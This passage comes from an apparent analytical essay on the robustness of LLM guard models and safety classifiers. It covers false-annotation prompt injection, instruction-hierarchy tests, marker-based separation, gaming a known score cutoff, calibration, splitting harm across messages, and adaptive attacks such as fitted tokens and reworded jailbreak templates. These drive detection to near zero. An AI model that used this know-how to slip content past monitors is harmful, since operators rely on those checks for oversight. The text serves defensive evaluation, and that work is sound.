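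Imitating a format might add to that effect. Chat models receive text inside tags that name its source, such as the user or an outside tool. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) placed text written by users and by the model itself inside tool tags, then examined the model's internal representations. Writing style largely determined which source the representations indicated, even when the tags contradicted it. The tags had the least effect on text in the model's own style. A guard model's verdict is also in its own style, so the model might represent a good copy as its own text too, though the experiment tested chat roles, not verdicts.

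### What OpenAI measured on gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI tested something close to persuasion when it released gpt-oss-safeguard. A trusted message told the model never to say a certain phrase, and a user message tried to make the model say it. In a companion test, the trusted message contained a password to keep secret. The trusted message was either a system message, which ranks highest, or a developer message, which ranks just below it. OpenAI ran the same tests on gpt-oss, the general-purpose models from which it made the guard models. The figures are scores out of 1, and higher is better:

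| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden phrase, developer against user | 0.909 | 0.789 | 0.661 | 0.439 |
| Forbidden phrase, system against user | 0.912 | 0.807 | 0.793 | 0.642 |
| Secret password, developer against user | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.946 | 0.921 |
| Secret password, system against user | 0.965 | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.930 |

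(OpenAI's own heading for the last column reads "120b", but the figures are the smaller model's.)

The guard models did worse than their base models at withholding a phrase. With a developer's instruction, the larger one failed in about 21% of cases, compared with 9% for its base model, and the smaller one failed in more than half. A guard model's verdict is a fixed phrase, so a model that a stranger can get to say particular words might also say "SAFE" when it shouldn't.

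The password results make it hard to conclude that the guard models had lost their general ability to prioritize trusted instructions. Every password score was above 0.92, and the larger guard model protected every password in the system-message test. OpenAI doesn't know why the guard models tend to score lower on these tests and calls for more research.

These were also chat tests, in which the models answered a user instead of labelling content. OpenAI recommends against using the guard models for chat, and published the results because people can download the models and do so anyway. A model trained for labelling may handle hostile text better when labelling is the task, so a score of 0.439 doesn't mean that 56% of injections would produce a false verdict.

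Still, the arrangement of roles in the tests resembles real use. According to Mozilla.ai's *gpt-oss-safeguard* page, its library puts the operator's policy in the system message and the content in the user message. The library accepts the content only as a single string, so an operator who wants the model to see the earlier conversation has to include it in that string, where only ordinary text shows who wrote what.

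### Getting the right text out

The simplest protection against parsing failures is to have the monitor put its verdict in a fixed field, so that no program has to search the text for it. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* describes a feature that makes a model's answer follow a developer's schema, with every required field present and only permitted values in it. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reported that a model from August 2024 followed complex schemas in 100% of tests, compared with less than 40% for an older model. Part of the improvement came from training, and the rest came from constraining the answer as the model writes it, so that it can't depart from the schema.

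Suppose the schema has one field for the verdict, which must be "safe" or "unsafe", and another for the explanation. The program reads the verdict field by name, so a verdict word quoted in the explanation has no effect. But the schema accepts either value, so it ensures only that the verdict has the right form, not that it is correct.

Software can also ignore the written answer and read a score from a fixed position. With Llama Guard, it would apply the score formula to the logits for "safe" and "unsafe" at the first position of the answer. That position comes after the message, so nothing a user types can occupy it.

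Even when the program reads the verdict from the right position, the message still influences the numbers there. In an invented example, a harmful message gives "unsafe" a lead of 1.0 over "safe", for a score of 0.73. Adding a false annotation lowers the lead by 2.0, to −1.0, and the score falls to 0.27, so a system with a cutoff of 0.5 lets the message through.

Reading the verdict from a fixed position works less well for gpt-oss-safeguard, because its conclusion follows reasoning of varying length. The program has to find the conclusion before scoring it, and any message that persuades the model has probably already done so during the reasoning.

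Sometimes a guard model returns no valid answer. OpenAI warns that even with a fixed schema, a model may refuse for safety reasons or hit a length limit before it finishes. Refusals are a realistic problem for guard models, which often judge the kind of material that language models learn to refuse. The safest rule is to block the message when this happens, as Mozilla.ai's integration of gpt-oss-safeguard does. It also records that it couldn't read a verdict, so an operator can count these cases separately from real violations and investigate a sudden rise.

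Blocking by default causes some false positives. It can also let outsiders interrupt a service, because an AI agent has to stop if it reads a web page that makes the guard model's answer unreadable. And it doesn't protect against a false "SAFE" that is correctly formatted.

### Marking off the judged text

Operators can put markers around the message to show the guard model where it starts and ends. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, measured how much markers help when there is no attacker. They asked 20 models to edit a pasted text with a casual remark from the user typed underneath, then checked whether the remark appeared in the edited text. When only a line break separated the two, the remark appeared in 7.7% to 66.7% of cases, depending on the model. A blank line did not significantly reduce that rate for any model.

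Markers around the pasted text significantly improved results in 19 of the 20. For gpt-oss-120b, the base of OpenAI's larger guard model, the rate fell from 39.3% to 18.3%. When the researchers also told the model to leave out anything outside the markers, the rate fell to 0.3%. Markers seem to work much better when the instructions explain what they are for.

Nobody had designed the remarks to defeat the markers, though, as an adversary would. If the markers never change, someone who knows them can copy one into a message and make the judged text appear to end early. Panthi and colleagues gave each marker a suffix that didn't occur in the pasted text. A guard model's operator could go further and draw a random suffix for every message, a kind of secret that Carlini and colleagues accept.

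The same experiment gives some reason to think that knowing a format helps an attacker. In 17 of the 20 models, remarks that matched the pasted text, such as a code comment typed under a piece of code, ended up in the result significantly more often than casual remarks. The two kinds of remark also differed in meaning, so style may not account for the whole difference.

Another approach is to use markers that no user can type. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) reserves special tokens for this purpose, and no ordinary text can form them. The markers don't need to be secret, as long as the tokenizer never produces a reserved token from a user's text.

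An unforgeable boundary is useful only if the model follows it, and *LTBD* (2026) notes that structural separation doesn't ensure this. It therefore trains the numerical representations of the markers themselves, so that each marker comes to signal the beginning or end of trusted or untrusted text. *ASIDE* (2025) also changes how the judged text is represented. It rotates the representation of every data token, so that the same word is represented differently in an instruction and in a message. This removes the overlap that Pant and colleagues identify at the input, but their argument about later layers would still apply if those layers mix instructions and data. Making such a change also requires access to the model's internals, so a customer of a cloud service has to wait for the vendor to make it.

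### Ranking instructions by their source

Developers can also train a model to give some sources priority over others. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), from OpenAI, argued that models are vulnerable because they often give text from strangers the same priority as text from an application's developer. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks system messages first, followed by developer messages, user messages and tool output. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it doesn't conflict with a higher-ranked one.

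Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trained a version of GPT-5-Mini to follow this order. In each exercise, a trusted message set a simple rule, and an attacking model wrote a less trusted message designed to make GPT-5-Mini break it. A short program then checked whether GPT-5-Mini had followed the rule. The researchers used programs instead of a language model as the judge because a model in training can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes. Average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and the model also improved against attacks that weren't in its training, such as fake system messages.

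A harder test used 127 paid people who could revise their attempts as often as they liked. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. When a second copy of the trained model also checked the replies, they succeeded on 7.1%. Fewer than one attempt in 200 worked against the trained model, but a motivated adversary may be willing to keep trying.

The larger gap for guard models is that ranking only settles conflicts between instructions. A false claim that a human has reviewed a message isn't an instruction, so it doesn't conflict with any higher-ranked one, and a model that ranked sources perfectly could still accept it. Training a guard model to follow the ranking also doesn't guarantee good results. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard on conflicts between system, developer and user messages, and it still scored below its base model on forbidden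 phrases.

### Checking the claim itself

Liu and Gao tried to make their code auditors rely less on assurances. Rewording the prompt didn't reliably help. The best wording, which presented each assurance as a claim to verify, raised accuracy by 18 points at first, but the gain did not replicate on new code. It worked better to have the model check each note against the code in a separate call, then show the auditor which notes had failed. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and not statistically significant.

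That step works because the code contains the evidence. A message can't show whether a human reviewed it, but the operator's records can. An operator could therefore keep the review status out of the guard model's input, tell the model to disregard any claim of review in the text, and have ordinary software exempt content that the records show as approved.

The false claim would still be in the message, where it might influence the verdict despite the instruction. Deleting everything that resembles an annotation would remove the claim, but could also make the monitor less effective. When Thornton stripped all comments from the code before review, the weaker models found fewer flaws, because some comments had been helping them.

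## What changes when the cutoff is known?

Someone who knows a cutoff knows how low a message has to score to get through. Because of the way operators choose cutoffs, lowering the cutoff in response would block many more harmless messages.

### How an operator chooses a cutoff

An operator usually starts with harmless traffic and decides what share of it the service can acceptably refuse. Suppose the limit is 0.1% and the operator has 100,000 ordinary conversations for testing. The operator runs the guard model on all of them, sorts the scores, and puts the cutoff at the 100th highest. Next, the operator scores a set of known harmful messages and counts how many fall below the cutoff. These are misses, which the operator has to accept unless it finds a better guard model.

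Cunningham and colleagues used this method when they set cutoffs to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. At that setting, about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts got a harmful reply past their best probe. Those attackers weren't responding to this probe or its cutoff, so the rate would probably be higher for attackers who were.

A refusal rate measured on one set of messages doesn't carry over exactly to another. Three earlier Anthropic systems with cutoffs set this way refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of production traffic. An average rate also doesn't show how refusals are distributed among users. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so chemists and biologists would probably get more than their share of false positives.

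For every million exchanges, the December 2025 rates of 5.5% and 0.05% come to 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals. The 0.38% refusal rate that Sharma and colleagues had reported a year earlier would have meant 3,800 refusals. Anthropic can accept so many escalations because each one only uses some computing, while a mistaken refusal leaves a user without an answer. The first cutoff can therefore be much stricter than the second. It also needs to be stricter, because the second classifier never receives a message that stays below the first cutoff.

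### Why rare misuse makes a lower cutoff expensive

Suppose that 10 exchanges in a million are real misuse, and that the system refuses 500 exchanges, including eight of those 10. The other 492 refusals fall on harmless exchanges. If a lower cutoff would stop a ninth harmful exchange but raise the total to 1,000 refusals, the operator would be refusing 499 more harmless exchanges to stop one more harmful one.

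Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, a comparison of language models as content moderators, expresses the trade-off as a cost:

R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

Here π is the share of content that is harmful, FA is the false positive rate, Miss is the share of harmful content that gets through, and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false positive. In the invented example, the lower cutoff is worthwhile only if λ is above about 500. One miss may well be worse than 500 wrongly refused questions to an operator worried about biological weapons, but surely not to one filtering insults.

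Hu's measurements show that the better choice of moderator can depend on how rare harmful content is. On a test set in which half the items were harmful, the general-purpose model OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful items and wrongly flagged about 10% of the harmless ones. Qwen2.5-32B missed only 9% but wrongly flagged 19%. If 5% of traffic is harmful and both kinds of error count equally, these rates give 12.0 errors per 100 items for OLMo and 18.1 for Qwen, so OLMo is the better choice even though it misses more than half of the harmful items. If a miss counts as ten errors, the totals become 36.4 and 22.0, and Qwen is the better choice.

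So far the harmful messages have stayed the same when the cutoff moves. An adversary who knows the cutoff can change them.

### How people respond to a known rule

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game with two players. The first publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The second sees the rule and can change the attributes the rule measures, at a cost. In one example, a school admits pupils partly by the number of books at home, because that number predicts success. Parents who know the rule can buy books that nobody reads.

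In the model, acceptance is worth +1 and rejection −1, so turning a rejection into an acceptance gains 2. A person therefore makes an alteration only if they lose less than 2 by making it, and they pick the one that works with the smallest loss. For a spammer, the loss is mostly in the message's usefulness. Removing a link to malware may get the message past the filter, but it also removes most of the reason for sending it.

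Whoever publishes the rule can plan for people adapting to it by setting a stricter cutoff than it would for people who never adapt. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives a simple example in which the best cutoff rises from 50 to 52 once people can inflate their scores. With a guard model, a low score passes, so the defender lowers the cutoff instead of raising it.

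Moving the cutoff works only if the score depends on things that are hard for an adversary to change. For a broad class of assumptions about how hard features are to change, Hardt and colleagues proved that the defender loses nothing by ignoring whatever people can change without effort. In their spam example, the number of words takes almost no effort to change, while links and contact details are hard for a spammer to give up. A guard model's score should likewise depend on what a text would enable someone to do, since rewording is easy. If the score depends mainly on wording, an adversary can lower it without losing anything, and moving the cutoff can't make up for that.

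Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. It beat a standard classifier even when spammers adapted only a little and the assumed costs were partly wrong. For costs without the structure their method assumes, they proved that finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method exists unless P equals NP.

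*Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to social media. In its model, a user wants to push a post towards a harmful trend. If the filter would remove the user's preferred version, the user may change it to the nearest version the filter allows. Posts should then pile up at the boundary. An unusual number of scores just below the cutoff would give an operator some reason to suspect gaming, although innocent borderline messages could produce the same pattern.

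These researchers calculated how people would respond instead of observing them. Hardt and colleagues simulated the spammers' adaptations, and Ahmadi and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data. Ahmadi and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people do adapt to moderation, for instance by changing hashtags or obscuring key terms. But real adversaries may not find the easiest alteration, or may find one that the researchers' model left out.

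The standard theory also assumes that people know the rule exactly. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) drops this assumption. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) let people know everything except the exact cutoff, for which they had only a range, and found that the ambiguity had "only limited effect".

### What it costs to move the cutoff

Suppose a guard model has a cutoff of 0.5, and an adversary can soften harmful content to lower its score by at most 0.2 points before the content stops being useful. In the terms of Hardt and colleagues, each 0.1 points of softening reduces the adversary's payoff by 1 and getting through adds 2, so softening stops being worthwhile at 0.2 points. Content that would have scored 0.65 can fall to 0.45 and pass. To catch everything that originally scored 0.5 or more, the operator has to lower the cutoff to 0.3.

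Now take a million messages, of which 10 are harmful. In their original form, two of the harmful messages score 0.10, two score 0.55, three score 0.65 and three score 0.90. Among the harmless messages, 500 score at least 0.5, another 250 score between 0.4 and 0.5, and another 450 score between 0.3 and 0.4. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| Cutoff | Harmful messages blocked if nobody adapts | Harmful messages blocked if every adversary softens by up to 0.2 | Harmless messages blocked |
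|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 3 | 500 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 6 | 750 |
| 0.3 | 8 | 8 | 1,200 |

When adversaries know the cutoff, five more harmful messages get through. The operator can stop them again by lowering the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.3, but this blocks 700 more harmless messages, or 140 for each harmful one. Going from 0.5 to 0.4 blocks about 83 more harmless messages for each harmful one stopped, while going from 0.4 to 0.3 blocks 225. The two harmful messages that scored 0.10 get through in every case.

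The lower cutoff also burdens honest people. A nurse whose question about overdoses scores 0.35 could ask it freely before, and now has to reword it or go without an answer. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) proved a general version of this in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*. They defined social burden as the average effort or expense required of people who deserve to pass in order to pass. Under their assumptions, social burden always rises when an institution uses a stricter cutoff to become more accurate against people who adapt.

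Milli and colleagues describe a range of reasonable cutoffs, from the one that would be best if nobody adapted to the one that is most accurate once everybody does. In the invented example, the range runs from 0.5 to 0.3, and an operator might sensibly choose 0.4. Milli and colleagues also found that the burden can fall more heavily on groups that are already disadvantaged. With guard models, one such group might be people whose legitimate work sounds dangerous, because their messages start closer to the cutoff.

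The figure of 0.2 matters most in this calculation and is the hardest to measure. Cunningham and colleagues report some related evidence from disguises that adversaries had used against Anthropic's earlier classifiers. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly when asked normally, but its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49% under two of the disguises. Disguising a request is different from softening it, but both leave the adversary with worse answers. The gap between the two results suggests that the loss in quality varies a lot. A defender should plan for the alteration that gets past the guard and degrades answers least, because an informed adversary will choose it.

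### Gaming a cutoff or following the policy

A message just below the cutoff may be one the policy is meant to allow. Microsoft's service has a default cutoff of medium, so it passes low-severity text by design. Under its published definitions, a violent scene in a novel counts as low if it doesn't glorify violence or show harmful intent. A novelist who reads the definitions and tones down a scene until it is rated low has complied with the policy.

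Threshold gaming means lowering a message's score while keeping the purpose that the policy forbids. Microsoft's definitions place instructions for seriously hurting people at medium severity, so a story containing such instructions is at least medium if they would still work, even if the classifier rates it low. A person usually can't tell this story from the novelist's scene by the score, but can by applying the written definitions. Comparing human and classifier ratings on a sample of messages near the cutoff is therefore a reasonable way to look for gaming.

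Hardt and colleagues judge the rule by whether it gives the right answer for the original input, so they count it as an error when an applicant who deserved rejection adapts and gets through. Ahmadi and colleagues consider it beneficial when someone changes a forbidden post to comply with the guidelines. For guard models, Ahmadi and colleagues' view seems right if the change removes the harm, but Hardt and colleagues' view seems right if it removes only the signs of harm.

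Staying below a known cutoff often removes part of the harm. Anthropic's testers counted a reply as harmful if it met at least half as many of the grading criteria as a reply from a model without safeguards. By that standard, an adversary who has to give up most of the detail has failed. The choice of one half is somewhat arbitrary, and an operator guarding against mass-casualty weapons might want a lower figure.

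If an operator lowered the cutoff from medium to low to stop adversaries from gaming it, the service would also block some requests for help. Microsoft's example of low-severity text about self-harm is a message from someone who is struggling after a friend's suicide and asks for advice.

### Does a score of 0.9 mean right nine times in ten?

It does if the guard model is calibrated. Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting verdicts into groups by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that were correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

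ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of verdicts in group m and N is the total. Suppose a guard model gives 80 verdicts with 95% confidence, of which 68 (85%) are correct, and 20 verdicts with 60% confidence, of which 12 (60%) are correct. The error is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0, or 8 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models in 2024 and found that all were poorly calibrated, and that calibration often got worse under attack. On one set of jailbreak attempts, WildGuard classified most messages correctly, with an F1 score of 92.8% (F1 combines misses and false positives into one figure), but its confidence was far off, with a calibration error of 34.9 points.

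Newer guard models aren't clearly better. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared their own guard model, LLaDA-Guard, with 12 others. The table shows five of the 13. Ranking quality measures how reliably harmful messages score above harmless ones, across all possible cutoffs. The last column shows how often each model flagged harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as a question about killing a mosquito, at a cutoff of 0.5.

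| Guard model | Calibration error (points, lower is better) | Ranking quality (out of 100) | Harmless but alarming prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8 | 92.7 | 12.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5 | 87.3 | 5.2% |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9 | 92.7 | 23.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7 | 84.1 | 6.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8 | 94.1 | 19.8% |

Llama Guard 4 was less well calibrated than Llama Guard 3, and its score was more than three times as bad on a measure that punishes confident mistakes most heavily. Qwen3Guard ranked messages best of all 13 models but had the largest calibration error of these five. The researchers ran it in strict mode, which probably added to its false positives. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2024 because the test sets differ, and error can vary widely between sets. WildGuard's error ranged from about 2 points on one of the seven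 sets to about 24 on another.

Hu found that four dedicated guard models were better calibrated than six general-purpose models, with average calibration errors of about 13 and 20.5 points. But a well-calibrated guard model could still miss many harmful items. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of them, and ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed 50.2%.

Overconfidence is fairly easy to correct with temperature scaling. The operator divides the gap between the two verdicts' logits by a fixed number, the temperature, before computing the score. A gap of 4.6 normally gives a score of 0.99, but a temperature of 2.7 lowers it to 0.85 and a temperature of 9 lowers it to 0.63. Hu needed temperatures from 2.7 to 9 for the general-purpose models, and the correction cut their calibration errors by a factor of 2.8 to 6.

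This calibration correction doesn't prevent threshold gaming, because it leaves the messages ranked in the same order. If an operator chooses the cutoff by refusal rate, as Anthropic does, the correction changes the cutoff's numerical value but not which messages the system blocks. Calibration matters more to an operator who picks 0.9 because it sounds like 90% certainty.

Even a perfectly calibrated score can mislead that operator if the test data contain a much higher share of harmful messages than real traffic does. Suppose a guard model is calibrated on a test set in which half the messages are harmful. Messages that score 0.9 then include nine harmful ones for every harmless one. If only one message in 100,000 is harmful in real use, and the messages otherwise resemble those in the test, the ratio becomes about nine harmful messages to 100,000 harmless ones. A message that scores 0.9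 then has roughly a 1 in 11,000 chance of being harmful.

Lek and colleagues also complicate the theory of gaming with a test in which they showed guard models each prompt a tenth at a time and recorded the score after each step. Scores often jumped from low to nearly certain when an alarming fragment appeared, though LLaDA-Guard's rose more smoothly. Unlike the others, LLaDA-Guard hides parts of the message and compares how well it can fill them in if the message is assumed to be safe or unsafe, so the whole text contributes to the score.

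In the invented example, softening lowered the score gradually. If a guard model's score jumps instead, few messages score between 0.3 and 0.5, so knowing which of the two is the cutoff hardly helps the adversary. An alteration either leaves the score near 1 or drops it below any cutoff the operator could practically use. This is an inference, because the experiment revealed prompts piece by piece and didn't test attempts to soften them. If it is right, knowing the exact cutoff helps most against systems whose scores vary smoothly, and against the others an adversary gains more from knowing what changes the score.

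### Harm spread over many messages

A cutoff limits the score of each message but not the number of messages. Suppose the cutoff is 0.5 and an adversary sends ten messages that each score 0.4, so all ten pass. If the scores are calibrated for this adversary's messages and the messages are independent, about four of the ten are harmful, and the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − 0.6^10, or 99.4%. Lowering the cutoff to 0.3 would stop these ten, but the adversary could send more messages with lower scores.

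Repeated attempts have a similar effect. Recorded jailbreaks got past Anthropic's best probe 1.4% of the time. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, 50 attempts would have about a 51% chance of at least one success. Real attempts by one person tend to resemble each other, so they probably fail together more often than this calculation assumes. But a person can also learn from each failed attempt to improve the next one.

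The hardest case for a cutoff is a series of questions that are each harmless and deserve their low scores, but whose answers together amount to something the policy forbids. The guard model has judged every message correctly, so neither a lower cutoff nor better calibration would help, and the adversary doesn't need to know the cutoff.

A guard model can catch such a combination if it sees all the pieces at once. Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks that scattered the parts of a harmful request through a longer, harmless text. These attacks often became detectable once the chatbot began to reply, because the reply put the parts back together. This was one reason Anthropic moved to a classifier that reads the request and the reply together. If someone spreads the pieces over separate conversations or several accounts, no single input to the classifier contains them all, so the operator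 needs account-level monitoring to connect them.

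## How well do guard models hold up when the test is adapted to them?

A guard model that misses 1 of 100 harmful requests in one test can miss all 100 in another, depending on how the testers word the requests. Benchmark tests use published prompts, which a guard model's developers may have seen or trained on. New-prompt tests use unpublished prompts that nobody designed for a particular guard model. Adaptive tests use prompts designed to get past one specific guard model.

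Only adaptive tests imitate an adversary who has studied the guard model. Their results depend on how much access the testers have and how hard they try, so a guard model may score well only because the test was weak.

### Public prompts and new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested whether ten downloadable guard models blocked harmful prompts and allowed harmless ones. Of the 1,445 prompts, 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The table shows five of the ten models, and its last column covers harmless prompts from both sets.

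| Guard model | Correct on public prompts | Correct on new prompts | Correct on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 91.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 97.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 64.1% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 65.7% |

Some of these drops are misleading because the two sets contain different mixes of prompts. About 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A model that allows nearly everything gets the harmless prompts right, so it scores better on the public set even if it is no better at spotting harm there.

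Young's totals make it possible to estimate the accuracy on harmful prompts alone. Qwen3Guard blocked about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones, so its drop is real. Llama Guard 3 8B blocked about 21% or 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the new ones. Its apparent drop of 26 points therefore comes almost entirely from the mix. (These estimates are rough. Young's counts for the separate sources add up to 1,545 prompts, not 1,445.)

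Young recommends judging guard models mainly by how well they generalize, and ranks Granite Guardian 3.2 5B first because its accuracy fell by only 6.5 points on new prompts. But that model and the runner-up, Llama Guard 3 1B, classified only about 65% of harmless prompts correctly, while the other eight all classified at least 88% correctly. A model that blocked everything would score 93% on the new prompts, so a small drop may reflect a tendency to overblock.

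It's also unclear why Qwen3Guard did so much worse on the new prompts. Young suspects that some models were trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges the results can't prove it. Most public prompts also ask openly for something harmful, while many of the new ones present the request as business or research. Young wrote the new prompts in styles that seemed likely to succeed.

Some of the labels are debatable too. In one new prompt, a bereaved customer asks a shop to accept a late return, and Young puts it in a category of prompts that should be refused. The message falls outside a guard model taxonomy that covers violent crime and weapons, so some of the "misses" may be correct under the model's own policy.

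Bassani and Sanchez (2025), at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, ran a cleaner comparison in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, keeping the requests the same and changing only the text around them. They tested 13 guard models and two set-ups of a general-purpose model, Mistral 7B, on 100 plainly harmful requests and 100 harmless ones.

In one test, Bassani and Sanchez put each request into a published jailbreak template, a ready-made text with a gap for any request. The template came in five versions, and a harmful request counted as missed if any version got it past the guard model. IBM's four Granite Guardian models each missed at most 2 of the 100 harmful requests. When Bassani and Sanchez reworded the template but kept its logic, the same four models each missed between 29 and 98. Of all 15 models tested, 14 did worse on the reworded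 template.

Part of the reason seems to be that three of the four Granite models learned to flag the original template largely regardless of the request inside it. They flagged at least 92% of the harmless requests in every version of that template. Without the harmless requests, their results on it would have looked nearly perfect.

Bassani and Sanchez also altered the requests with misspellings, disguised keywords, ciphers and indirect wording, without fitting these changes to any guard model. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 1 of the 100 harmful requests in their original form and 32 in indirect wording. The Granite models missed at most 9 in indirect wording and hardly any with misspellings. But they flagged many harmless requests with misspelled keywords, in one case 62%, so some of their robustness probably comes from treating unusual text as harmful.

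### Answers without a verdict

Two of the models in Young's test sometimes replied to a message as a chatbot would instead of judging it. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1%. Some of these replies contained content the guard model should have flagged, such as a complete fake news article. Others were harmless, such as a customer service role-play.

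The two percentages therefore measure how often the models stopped doing their task, whether or not the reply was harmful. Young found these replies with an automated search for long, conversational answers and checked only a sample by hand.

Young warns that this failure turns a safety tool into a source of harmful text, but usually a program reads the guard model's answer and the user never sees it. The greater danger is that the program lets the message through instead of failing closed.

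Failing closed also affects how to read Young's error rates. On 28 new prompts with a business theme, the models were wrong 96.8% of the time but let the prompt through only 87.3% of the time. In the remaining errors, they apparently gave no readable verdict, and a system that fails closed would have blocked those prompts.

Young also gave five of the models instructions written for other guard models. Across seven sets of instructions, Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only 1 point, while ShieldGemma 2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. An operator who changes a guard model's instructions, perhaps to make its format less predictable, should measure its accuracy again. Young suggests that steady accuracy across instructions may be a sign of good generalization, but Qwen3Guard, the steadiest of the five, had the largest drop in accuracy on new prompts.

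### Tests fitted to one guard model

Bassani and Sanchez adapted their test to each guard model by using the model's weights to optimize a short addition to each harmful request. With a one-token addition, the models missed 44.5% of the requests on average, compared with about 7% without it. With four tokens, every model missed at least 81%.

The table shows how many of the 100 harmful requests five of the models missed in each test:

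| Guard model | Original form | Published template | Reworded template | Fitted, one token | Fitted, four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 1 | 0 | 98 | 41 | 100 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 1 | 2 | 52 | 13 | 98 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1 | 15 | 68 | 54 | 100 |
| MD-Judge | 3 | 70 | 85 | 78 | 100 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 28 | 33 | 80 | 61 | 97 |

All five models missed more requests in the reworded template, which wasn't fitted to them, than with one fitted token added, so an adaptive test isn't always the hardest one. Granite Guardian 3.1 8B missed 13 requests with one fitted token and 98 with four, so it would have seemed fairly robust if Bassani and Sanchez had stopped at one.

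The test measured only whether the guard model let the request through, not whether the chatbot behind it would have answered. Bassani and Sanchez used only English prompts, tested mostly models of up to about 10 billion parameters, and included no commercial moderation services. They say their study, with 100 blatant requests, can reveal weaknesses but can't establish that a model is robust.

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) included the chatbot in their adaptive test of LADE, the detector they propose in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*. LADE uses the protected chatbot's own probabilities instead of a separate guard model. Before the chatbot replies, LADE compares the probabilities of 500 possible first tokens with the patterns that known harmful requests produce. It blocks the message if the average distance to the five most similar patterns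 is no greater than a cutoff.

The researchers started from a standard automated attack, which searches for an addition to a harmful prompt that makes the chatbot begin a harmful reply. For the adaptive version they gave the search a second goal, getting the prompt past the detector. They had full access to every detector. For LADE this included the known harmful requests, the exact distance calculation and the cutoff. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that each detector caught:

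| Detector | Standard attack | Adaptive attack (50 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 61.3% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 91.7% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 100% | 2% |
| WildGuard 7B | 99.7% | 22% |
| LADE | 100% | 48% |

The two columns probably don't cover the same prompts. A rate of 91.7% is impossible with 50 prompts but matches 275 out of 300, and elsewhere in the paper the researchers used 50 such prompts for each of six chatbots. The drop in detection is still far too large for chance or a different selection of prompts to explain. Catching none of 50 prompts is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 7%.

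LADE's result is less certain. It caught 24 of the 50 prompts (48%), which is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 61%. This original version did worse in a later test in the same paper. Lee and colleagues had updated LADE with examples of prompts that had got past it, so that it would block similar ones. When they repeated the adaptive attack against the updated version, it caught 48% of the prompts, but the original caught only 24% of them.

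The same update shows why a defence needs a new adaptive test after every change, as Athalye and colleagues recommended. On prompts from an older attack, it raised LADE's detection rate from 42% to 93.5%, but the rate was 48% against an attack fitted to the updated version. The update also raised the false positive rate from 2.2% to 5.4%.

Lee and colleagues attribute LADE's advantage over the guard models to the risk that fooling LADE also spoils the harmful reply. An adversary can fool a separate guard model without affecting the chatbot, but fooling LADE requires changing the chatbot's own first-token probabilities. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate this effect. The table also doesn't show how many of the 26 prompts that got past LADE produced a harmful answer.

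The researchers were comparing their own defence with its competitors, so their results call for some caution. But they gave every method the same number of prompts and search steps, and they state that LADE isn't fully robust and that results from one kind of attack aren't conclusive.

Because the testers had full access, these figures don't show how often outsiders could get past a private classifier.

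### A defence that held against a weak test

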